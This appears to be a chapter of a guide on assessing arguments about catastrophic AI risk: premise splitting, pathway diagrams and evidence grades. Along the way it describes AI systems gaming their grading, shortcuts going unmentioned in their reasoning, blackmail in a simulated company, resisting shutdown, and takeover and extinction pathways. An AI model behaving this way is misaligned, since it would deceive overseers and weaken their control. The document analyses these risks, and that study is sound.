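The last step tests whether two claims are separate. The invented argument about AI agents has five premises, stated and unstated, and therefore ten pairs. For each pair, we try to imagine a sensible person who accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and another who does the reverse. If we can easily describe both people, each claim needs its own evidence. Ngo's six arguments for AI safety are separate in this sense.

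In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of the areas of thinking that matter to the economy. The concerned group's figure was 88%. Yet the sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Evidence that AI is improving fast therefore does little to resolve their disagreement, because both groups already expect very capable AI. To persuade these sceptics, an advocate has to argue for one of the later claims, such as that the AI would have goals incompatible with human survival.

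In other cases, one claim depends on another. According to the models in the podcast study, Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed on seven points, but four of these would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. One of the four was whether developers can rely on built-in guardrails, such as a rule to obey humans. Besides the question of gradual progress, the two root disagreements were whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones, and whether the fact that people have historically found defences against new technologies applies to disasters that allow no second chance. An assessor who treated all seven points as separate would overstate how much there is to resolve.

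The same kind of test can be applied to whole conclusions, by asking whether one person could consistently believe a pair of them. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and found that 82% of the pairs on existential risk conflicted, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. On relationships, for example, one guest might think that AI companions can relieve loneliness and another that they make it easier to avoid people, and both could be right.

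Two claims can pass this test and still be statistically dependent. You can believe that Ravi will miss the picnic without believing it will rain, even though rain would make his absence more likely.

### Signs of a bad split

Even a careful-looking split can misrepresent the argument. One sign of this is a premise that already contains most of the conclusion. Müller and Cannon's first premise makes two claims, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that it would be out of human control. Much of a sceptic's doubt is about the second claim, so it should be listed separately, with the reasons for it underneath.

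Reassuring arguments have the same fault. In the models' version of LeCun's argument, one premise is that better AI systems are more useful and more controllable, and so "safe by design". The conclusion is that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the premise for the same reasons. LeCun supports the premise with the example of jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades by refining their design. An assessor should list that comparison as the premise and ask how far AI resembles a jet engine.

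A premise that the author would reject is a sign that we have reconstructed the argument badly. Almost any argument looks foolish if we add a foolish premise, such as the idea that an AI must become conscious before it can be dangerous. When an argument leaves a premise unstated, we should supply the weakest one that supports the conclusion. For example, to argue that an AI might resist shutdown, someone needs only the premise that shutdown would interfere with its task. Adding that the AI fears death doesn't strengthen the argument, and it makes the argument easier to mock.

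Charity can also go too far. If an author says that disaster is certain and an assessor changes this to "possible", the argument becomes easier to defend but is no longer the author's. It is better to write down both versions and label the second as a repair.

Leaving out a premise can do as much damage as adding one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned and sceptical groups summarised each other's arguments well. But a commenter there noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and that the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. Without that point, a reader might assume that extinction is the outcome that requires many things to happen. The surest way to catch such an omission is to show the list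 of premises to someone who believes the argument and ask what is missing.

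## Drawing the pathways: required steps, alternatives and shared causes

A list of premises doesn't show whether two of them must both be true for the conclusion to follow or whether either is enough. Anyone who draws the argument as a diagram has to decide which.

Engineers use diagrams of this kind, called fault trees, to work out how a machine could fail. They write the failure at the top and its possible causes underneath, and mark whether the failure needs all of the causes or only one. A similar method works for a pathway to catastrophe:

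1. Write the starting failure at one end of the page and the outcome at the other.
2. Fill in the steps between them. Beside each arrow, write the reason for thinking that one step leads to the next.
3. Cross out each step in turn and ask whether the outcome could still happen. If it could, the step is optional, so move it to the side.
4. Under each required step, list the different ways it could come about.
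5. Circle any shared condition that several steps or pathways depend on.
6. Add an empty box for the residual, the routes that nobody has listed.

The four-step pathway behind the shipping story ended with an agent that costs too much to stop. Drawing it shows that this endpoint isn't one of the four outcomes. A scheduling system that nobody dares to switch off is a serious problem for ports, but humanity still has plenty of influence over its future. To end in permanent disempowerment, the pathway needs two more steps, and some of the original steps are too narrow.

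| Required step | Different ways it could come about |
|---|---|
| An AI agent pursues a harmful aim | Training produces the aim by accident, or somebody supplies it on purpose |
| The agent has the access it needs | It breaks into other systems, or its operators grant access for convenience |
| Nobody stops it early | Overseers miss the problem, or see it and lack the authority to act |
| Stopping it later costs too much | Firms no longer employ people who can do the work, or a shutdown would interrupt food supplies |
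| The same thing happens across most of the economy | One agent spreads, or thousands of firms make similar choices separately |
| People never regain the ability to manage without AI | Skills and institutions die out, or AI systems defeat every attempt |

In the story, the agent also copied itself onto servers abroad. The pathway doesn't require this step, because if the ports depend on the agent, nobody will switch off the original either. A reader can therefore find the copies far-fetched without having a reason to reject the rest of the pathway.

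### From a local failure to a permanent loss

The shipping pathway is slow and fairly quiet, but Sienicki and Sienicki describe a more violent route in their main model. A failure or misuse of AI has real effects, those effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and the survivors can't preserve or rebuild what they need for a viable future.

Each arrow needs its own argument and its own kind of evidence. Tests of AI systems can provide evidence about the starting failure, while research on power grids and other networks can provide evidence about how it spreads. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study in which failures cascaded through mathematical models of linked networks, but they add that applying it to real infrastructure requires evidence about actual connections and protections. Neither kind of research can establish whether people could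 recover. Someone who claims that survivors would never rebuild has to explain what would still prevent them from doing so after a thousand years.

A single arrow in a diagram can stand for several required steps. One example is switching off a dangerous AI, which people often describe as simple. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this works in many settings, such as when a model runs on known machines. But somebody must recognise the danger in time, find the components responsible and shut them down without creating a worse hazard, and a failure at any of these steps prevents a successful shutdown. Even a successful shutdown may come after other people and systems have acted on what the AI produced.

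Intervention can still succeed after a shutdown fails. Automatic limits can block a dangerous action before anyone understands the problem, and a tested backup makes it less disruptive to switch off a system that people depend on. Anyone arguing that a scenario would end in catastrophe has to explain why these measures would fail too, and anyone relying on the off switch for reassurance has to explain why it would work.

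Sienicki and Sienicki treat their sequence as an illustration. Extinction could occur during the catastrophe, without a separate stage of failed recovery. Permanent disempowerment may not involve a catastrophe, so an assessor who drew the catastrophe as a required step for every existential outcome would omit that route.

The pathways also shouldn't treat every property of the AI itself as required. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss capability, autonomy, access to other systems, persistence and strategic skill. Requiring all five would make a system with no autonomy harmless by definition, even though a person could use one to help make a weapon.

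Their model contains no probability estimates. An assessor can use it to see that an argument omits the steps between collapse and extinction, but not to tell whether a complete pathway has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

### What several steps depend on

Two services can fail together because they share a weakness or because the failure of one brings down the other. Sienicki and Sienicki call these common-mode failure and propagation. Suppose hospitals and banks lose their computers on the same morning. If both use the same faulty software, the software is a shared condition, and an arrow runs from it to each service. If the banks failed because the hospitals did, one arrow runs from hospitals to banks. Separating the two networks might stop propagation, but it wouldn't repair software that both use.

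Safeguards can also share weaknesses. A company might test its AI before release, monitor it afterwards and keep an emergency team ready. If all three safeguards rely on the same AI model to spot suspicious behaviour, one blind spot in that model could defeat them all. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the number of safeguards less informative than what they depend on.

In a report on loss of control, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research focus on a shared condition that they call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. A diagram would show the vulnerable state as a required step and the two triggers as alternatives.

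Solving alignment would remove one trigger and leave the other. Stix and colleagues concentrate their advice on limiting what AI systems can reach and do, which would weaken both routes. They also think it highly likely that society would eventually encounter a threat of this kind. That claim is much stronger than the diagram can support, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

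### Ways of sorting the pathways

The best way to group several pathways depends on the assessor's purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It groups them by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself.

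This division helps identify whose behaviour has to change. A treaty between states, for example, might do little about a lone attacker. But the division covers only killing, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment. It also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, which Critch and Tsimerman explicitly exclude.

It can also be hard to tell whether an extinction was intended. In their story of unintended extinction, machines come to dominate the economy and cover farmland with solar panels. They kill some human protesters "as pests", and most of the remaining people starve. To classify this extinction as unintended, an assessor has to judge that starvation rather than the killing ended humanity.

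The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI into decisive ones, which strike suddenly, and accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some event causes it to collapse. This division helps in thinking about warning time, because emergency plans suit a sudden attack, but a slow decline needs continual monitoring.

The speed of a pathway does not determine its outcome. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, a sudden nuclear escalation could leave survivors at bare subsistence, and AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once. The second pathway has a slow part and a fast part, so the labels "slow" and "fast" should apply to individual steps rather than to whole pathways.

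A single division of risks may be too coarse for choosing safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six risks on seven dimensions. The risks are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether AI causes it by succeeding or by failing, and whether it comes from one system or several interacting ones. If two risks involve deliberate misuse, checking customers' identities may help with both.

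But risks with similar profiles can follow very different pathways. Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks get the same entry on six of Chin's seven dimensions, but an attacker using a biological virus has to produce and release something physical, while a cyberattack can be entirely digital. Chin therefore also draws a flowchart for each risk, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Some entries in the profiles are debatable. For example, Chin classes the harm from weapons of mass destruction as mostly confined to those directly involved, which hardly fits a pandemic.

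Stix and colleagues sort scenarios by how much control people lose. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction. These categories can help a government avoid overreacting to a misbehaving chatbot or underreacting to a national emergency.

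To fill the categories, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of these were about extinction and eight were about lesser disasters such as pandemics, war and damage to infrastructure. They plotted each scenario by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, but used the same cost estimate for both. Their graph therefore can't show the difference between a brief but terrible disaster and a milder one that nobody can stop. They left human disempowerment out of the report because it was too uncertain for their method.

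Researchers have occasionally asked experts about separate scenarios. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a gradual loss of control, war and misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were unsure of their own answers.

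The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is best read as a record of opinion at the time. A larger one from 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also listed scenarios separately but asked how much concern each deserved. More than half of the respondents thought that six of them, including the spread of false information and worsening inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers don't measure probability, since people may worry about an unlikely disaster because it would be so bad. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 question with a comparable group since.

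### Listing the ways to survive

It is also possible to start from the other end. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
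- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight.** Powerful AI arrives with dangerous goals, and people reliably detect and disable it.

They picture these as four stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but we are destroyed only if all four fail. To judge whether a later slice would work, we have to assume that the earlier ones have failed. Oversight, for instance, has to work on AI systems that are both powerful and misaligned.

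This approach requires sceptics to say which slice will hold and why, rather than only object that a story of destruction is speculative. Cappelen and colleagues think every answer is difficult. A technical plateau would have to occur despite the talent and money going into AI, and a ban would need worldwide agreement. They doubt that oversight would be enough because small risks accumulate over time. That argument depends heavily on their horizon of a few thousand years and is less persuasive for the next thirty.

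Cappelen and colleagues argue against the alignment route on the grounds that companies will build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and favour some people over others, and that such systems will come into serious conflict with humans. Svarc's published reply, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that this argument is missing a step between conflict and destruction. Countries also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into serious conflict with humans, but nobody would conclude that they will destroy humanity without also hearing how, perhaps through nuclear weapons and the kind of people who control them.

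Svarc finds another gap in the argument that AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. The argument needs the stronger premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if this destroyed humanity.

In their response, Cappelen and colleagues say they are sympathetic to both points and never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely. They add that fear of one another is part of what keeps countries in check, and that people may be unable to frighten an AI vastly more powerful than they are. This supplies part of the missing arrow by explaining why a conflict might have no natural limit, but it doesn't explain why the AI would want to go that far.

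They also suggest breaking the argument about power into three questions. How likely is an AI to seek power and self-preservation? How likely are people to treat it very badly, for instance by constantly replacing it and frustrating its goals? If both happen, how likely is a catastrophe? This split is helpful as long as nobody draws bad treatment as a required step. An AI might become dangerous without being treated badly, so the three questions may describe only one route to catastrophe.

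The philosopher Leonard Dung raises a more general problem with the method, which is that any list is likely to be incomplete. Leaving out ways to survive makes doom look too probable, and leaving out ways to be destroyed makes it look too improbable. Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world in which many superhuman AI systems, none of them under human control, prevent one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a kind of oversight, but their arguments against oversight don't obviously apply to it.

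Dung recommends making both lists and treating the results as an upper and a lower limit on the probability of doom. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add the extra survival story, but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison favours their method, because we know from experience why people miss parties and have no such experience of how a civilisation might survive superhuman AI.

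The limits also hold only if the estimates for the listed items are sound and each survival story really ends in survival. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over the race to build AI without ever building a powerful system. Technical barriers would have prevented powerful AI, but the disaster would still have happened.

### Where the drawings go wrong

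An assessor can easily list the same mechanism twice. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a deadly pathogen in desperation. An assessor might file this under war, engineered pandemics and corporate power, and so count it three times. Critch and Tsimerman avoid this by putting their categories in order and assigning each scenario to the first that fits. To check whether two branches overlap, an assessor can imagine a newspaper report of the disaster and see whether it could illustrate both.

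The opposite mistake is to merge different mechanisms because they have the same name. "Cyberattack" could mean a criminal using an obedient AI or an AI acting on its own aims, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

Optional details often look like required steps because the writer needed an example. Chin's flowchart for sudden loss of control goes from a superintelligent AI, to the AI creating bioweapons and building drones, to human extinction. Chin took this from a fictional scenario and acknowledges that some readers may find it unrealistic. Extinction doesn't require drones, so the required step should be that the AI obtains some means of killing everyone, with bioweapons and drones listed underneath as possible means. The examples still matter, because if nobody can name a credible way for a step to happen, wording it more generally doesn't make it more believable.

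Missing branches are the hardest mistake to see. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch was the cause, and attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems".

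Other people saw a shorter version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the estimates of people who saw the full version, that branch should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to 14%. When a different set of three branches was missing, it should have been about 61% but was 23%. Car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. Some people may have filed the missing causes under a branch that was still there, but for the most part they overlooked what they weren't shown.

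The same experiments showed that people gave a branch more weight when it was split into two, as support theory would predict. Misalignment may therefore look more likely than misuse if it is drawn as five branches and misuse as one.

An empty box for unlisted pathways stops readers from treating the listed ones as complete, but otherwise helps little. The people looking at the car diagram had such a box, and Dung argues that nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a set of scenarios without some idea of what it contains. The better remedy is to show the pathway diagram to people who expect different disasters, or none, and ask them what they would add.

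### When pathways interact

A critic might object that the pathways are not really separate, because real disasters combine them. In Chin's example, an AI race raises international tension, and an authoritarian government then uses AI to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe failures that reinforce each other, as when a communications breakdown delays repairs and the delay prolongs the breakdown. Each problem might look manageable to an assessor who examined it alone.

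This is a good reason to draw arrows *between* pathways while keeping the pathways separate. The claim that an AI race makes cyberattacks more dangerous is a causal claim, so its arrow needs a reason beside it like any other. A loop can be drawn as a series of dated stages, with communications down on Monday, repairs running late on Wednesday and communications still down on Friday. Each stage then has its own chance of being interrupted.

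Interactions don't always make things worse. Economic damage might reduce the money available for repairs, but a frightening accident might also persuade governments to act. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe how one safeguard's success could prevent another. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and some years later a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, and they admit that the size of the effect is hard to estimate. A diagram with no arrow between oversight and a ban would omit this interaction.

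The objection is strongest when nobody knows in advance which parts will interact. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily wiping out almost $1 trillion. As Chin recounts, one very large sell order set off selling by high-speed trading programs, which reacted to one another. A list of the ways each program could fail on its own might well have missed this. The residual therefore has to cover unforeseen combinations of familiar steps as well as new routes, and in a tightly connected system it should be larger than it looks from the drawing.

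## Judging how well each step is supported

A diagram of a scenario can show an everyday event and one that nobody has ever made happen in boxes of the same size. An assessor should therefore note what kind of evidence supports each step before estimating its probability.

### A scale for evidence

Four grades are enough for most arguments about AI.

| Grade | What supports the step | Example |
|---|---|---|
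| Observed | It has happened in deployed systems or in real training. | Criminals use AI for fraud. |
| Tested | Researchers have produced it in a situation they built for the purpose. | An AI agent blackmails an invented executive in a simulated company. |
| Theoretical | Someone has argued for it from what we know, but it concerns systems that nobody has built. | AI agents run most of the economy and become too costly to switch off. |
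| Undemonstrated | It needs a capability or a physical process that nobody has shown. | Artificial machines the size of bacteria copy themselves out of air and sunlight. |

The grades describe evidence and are not probabilities, which have to be estimated separately. In 1938, a careful assessor would have called a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction undemonstrated because nobody had produced one, yet physicists had one running in Chicago by the end of 1942. Conversely, a step that has been observed can still be extremely rare.

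The grade depends heavily on how we word the step. "AI models cheat" is observed if it means that they exploit faulty tests of their work, but the same evidence barely supports the claim that they deceive their developers to gain power. When a step has several requirements, it should get the grade of the least supported one.

A step moves up the scale when someone sees it in less artificial conditions. Suppose an agent hides a mistake in an experiment where its instructions told it to avoid criticism at all costs. If another team gets the same behaviour without that instruction, the finding is stronger, but the step still counts only as tested. It would count as observed if a company found the behaviour in the records of agents doing ordinary work for customers. A step moves down if other teams can't reproduce the result, or if a more mundane explanation fits equally well (perhaps the agent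 had lost the file). It can also move down if developers change their systems so much that an old finding no longer describes the ones in use.

Evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the next. Muddy footprints under the window are good evidence that a burglar got into the garden, but they are almost no help in judging whether the burglar could open the safe. Occasionally one finding bears on two steps, as it would if the footprints led back to a locksmith's van, and the assessor should then be able to explain the connection.

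### Models that take shortcuts

Many pathways start with an AI system that scores well without doing what people wanted, like the shop's agent that deleted bad reviews. Researchers call this reward hacking.

This step has been observed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its own grading in rare cases during training.

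Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it to catch bad behaviour. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

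In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both the behaviour and the training were real, but the run was small and was not part of any released model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

This result also bears on a later step, in which overseers fail to notice a problem, because reading a model's reasoning is one way they could notice it. Training made certain words less likely to appear, but this could happen without any plan on the model's part, so the result does not show that the model was trying to hide anything.

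There is even less evidence on whether a model that cheats at its tasks would go on to resist human control. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging safety monitoring, and Dragan and Popa report that it didn't. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. But in other experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks sometimes began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The link between cheating and wider misbehaviour has therefore been tested, with mixed results. A sustained attempt by an AI to take power from human institutions is still theoretical.

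### AI speeding up AI research

Arguments that AI will suddenly leap ahead usually rely on AI helping to build better AI. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are now improving. The central estimate, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

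So this step has been observed, at least at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has to observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the increase. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,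 "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold is theoretical because, by the company's own account, it rested largely on a forecast, though most people who heard it would assume that the company had measured something. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the published evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If she is right, METR's findings, rather than Anthropic's statement, justify the stronger grade.

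Some earlier evidence for the same step was much weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and partly because people are bad at answering questions like these. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer.

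The acceleration may not extend to every company. One heading in the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and another states that AI is automating parts of the work while people remain involved. An assessor should therefore describe the acceleration as "observed at Anthropic" and leave open whether it is occurring at other companies.

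The later steps in the pathway also matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These findings are consistent because faster research is one step and catastrophe is several steps further on.

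One of the steps in between is compounding, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cotra writes that *if* acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation and reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Progress at double the old rate makes compounding more credible, but a shortage of computer chips, or experiments that take a fixed time to run, could still limit it, and a bottleneck may not be visible until someone reaches it. For now, compounding that goes all the way to superintelligence is theoretical. It may be hard to tell when that changes, because the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

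### AI helping novices in the laboratory

Nielsen's doomsday cult needs somebody who can make a virus, and AI might let more people make one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested a small part of this claim in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that stand in for stages of virus research. About half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

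In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could well have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

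Some of the other results lean towards AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the rest, although this could also be chance. The AI group got further through almost every stage of the work. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the data, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is thus fairly good evidence against an enormous benefit from those models, and poor evidence against a modest one. (Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.)

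Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 seems to conflict with this, because it treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that are not novel. However, the novices used models that were more than a year older. A company may also apply a threshold as a precaution when it can't rule the danger out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and such a decision doesn't show how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

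A trial has tested this step, but its results were inconclusive for mid-2025 models, and no comparable trial has tested current ones. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. So even a large benefit from AI would not have shown that a novice using it could cause mass casualties.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

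Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contains one of the most ridiculed steps in arguments about AI. He imagines a superintelligent AI that designs microscopic machines made of a diamond-like material and gets people to produce the first components without knowing what they are for. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment.

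A physicist who blogs as titotal examined this idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023). The idea goes back to older proposals for building diamond-like structures atom by atom, and titotal found very little experimental work behind them. Researchers had moved individual atoms on surfaces, mostly silicon, but nobody had built even a simple machine this way, let alone one that could copy itself.

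In titotal's view, a superior intelligence would still need to run experiments. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so designers use approximations and check them in a laboratory. Laboratory work takes time and equipment, and it gives people a chance to notice what is happening.

Yudkowsky answers the claim that such nanomachines are impossible by pointing to living cells, which are molecular machines that copy themselves. He doubts that cells are the best such machines possible, since evolution can reach a design only through many small changes, each of them useful. Proteins, for example, hold their shape largely through forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted this remarkably well. He presents the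 nanomachines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because a much more intelligent being should be able to find a better route than one a human can think of.

Yudkowsky's story requires an AI to get from a design to a working, world-spanning swarm of self-copying diamond machines before people notice and stop it, and nobody has shown anything close to that. Cells show that self-copying machinery is possible, and a survey of disappointing experiments can't show that a diamond version is impossible. But knowing that something is possible doesn't tell us how quickly it can be built or how much testing it will need. Birds proved in 1800 that heavy things could fly, but nobody could have worked out from a bird how long it would take to build an aeroplane, or whether anyone could do it without test flights.

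This also makes it a poor lower bound on what an AI could do. A lower bound has to be something we are confident the AI could achieve, and this process may not work at all.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's wider argument, which doesn't depend on the nanomachines, just as Chin's flowchart doesn't depend on the drones. But an advocate who relies on other means of killing everyone should name them and accept a separate grade for each.

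### From mass death to extinction

Even if an AI found a way to kill billions of people, evidence about those deaths would be of little use in judging whether the last few thousand would die too.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by three researchers at RAND, examines this step. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they ignored any disaster that left a viable population.

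They examined three mechanisms:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction by this route.
- **Engineered pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
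- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary carbon emissions would not be enough. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and in sufficient quantities they could leave no habitable place on Earth.

The study's conclusions about the second and third mechanisms are guarded. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They call heating the planet a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but say it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

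According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept itself running after the people who maintain it had died. The scenario requires all four steps, so it can be no better supported than the weakest of them. No AI today can keep power stations and data centres running without people, so this route to extinction is undemonstrated even if the evidence for the earlier steps is good.

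The study has some large gaps, though. The team considered three mechanisms, mostly one at a time, although they note that an attacker might combine them and that the next natural disaster could kill a small surviving population. They also assumed that the AI would have to kill everyone while humans resisted, but an AI that had already taken permanent control of the world could take centuries. And their claim that extinction requires somebody to aim for it holds only for the mechanisms they examined. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels, extinction may not require anyone to aim for it.

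RAND's study therefore makes particular routes from mass death to extinction less plausible, for physical reasons that a reader can check. It has no bearing on permanent disempowerment.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

How plausible a claim sounds depends on what a person has read and watched, not on whether it is true. Discussing a tax return with a machine would have sounded like science fiction in 2015, but people now do it.

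Confident predictions that AI can't do something have often been wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a research problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof and a computer-checked version of it.

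This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a step by claiming that no AI could ever reason that well, but it is a much weaker reason to believe in nanomachines. An AI can write a proof, have another program check it, and try again thousands of times a day, all on a computer. Work on materials or living cells involves breakages, unexpected physical results, and waiting for processes, such as cell division, that a clever experimenter can't speed up just by being clever.

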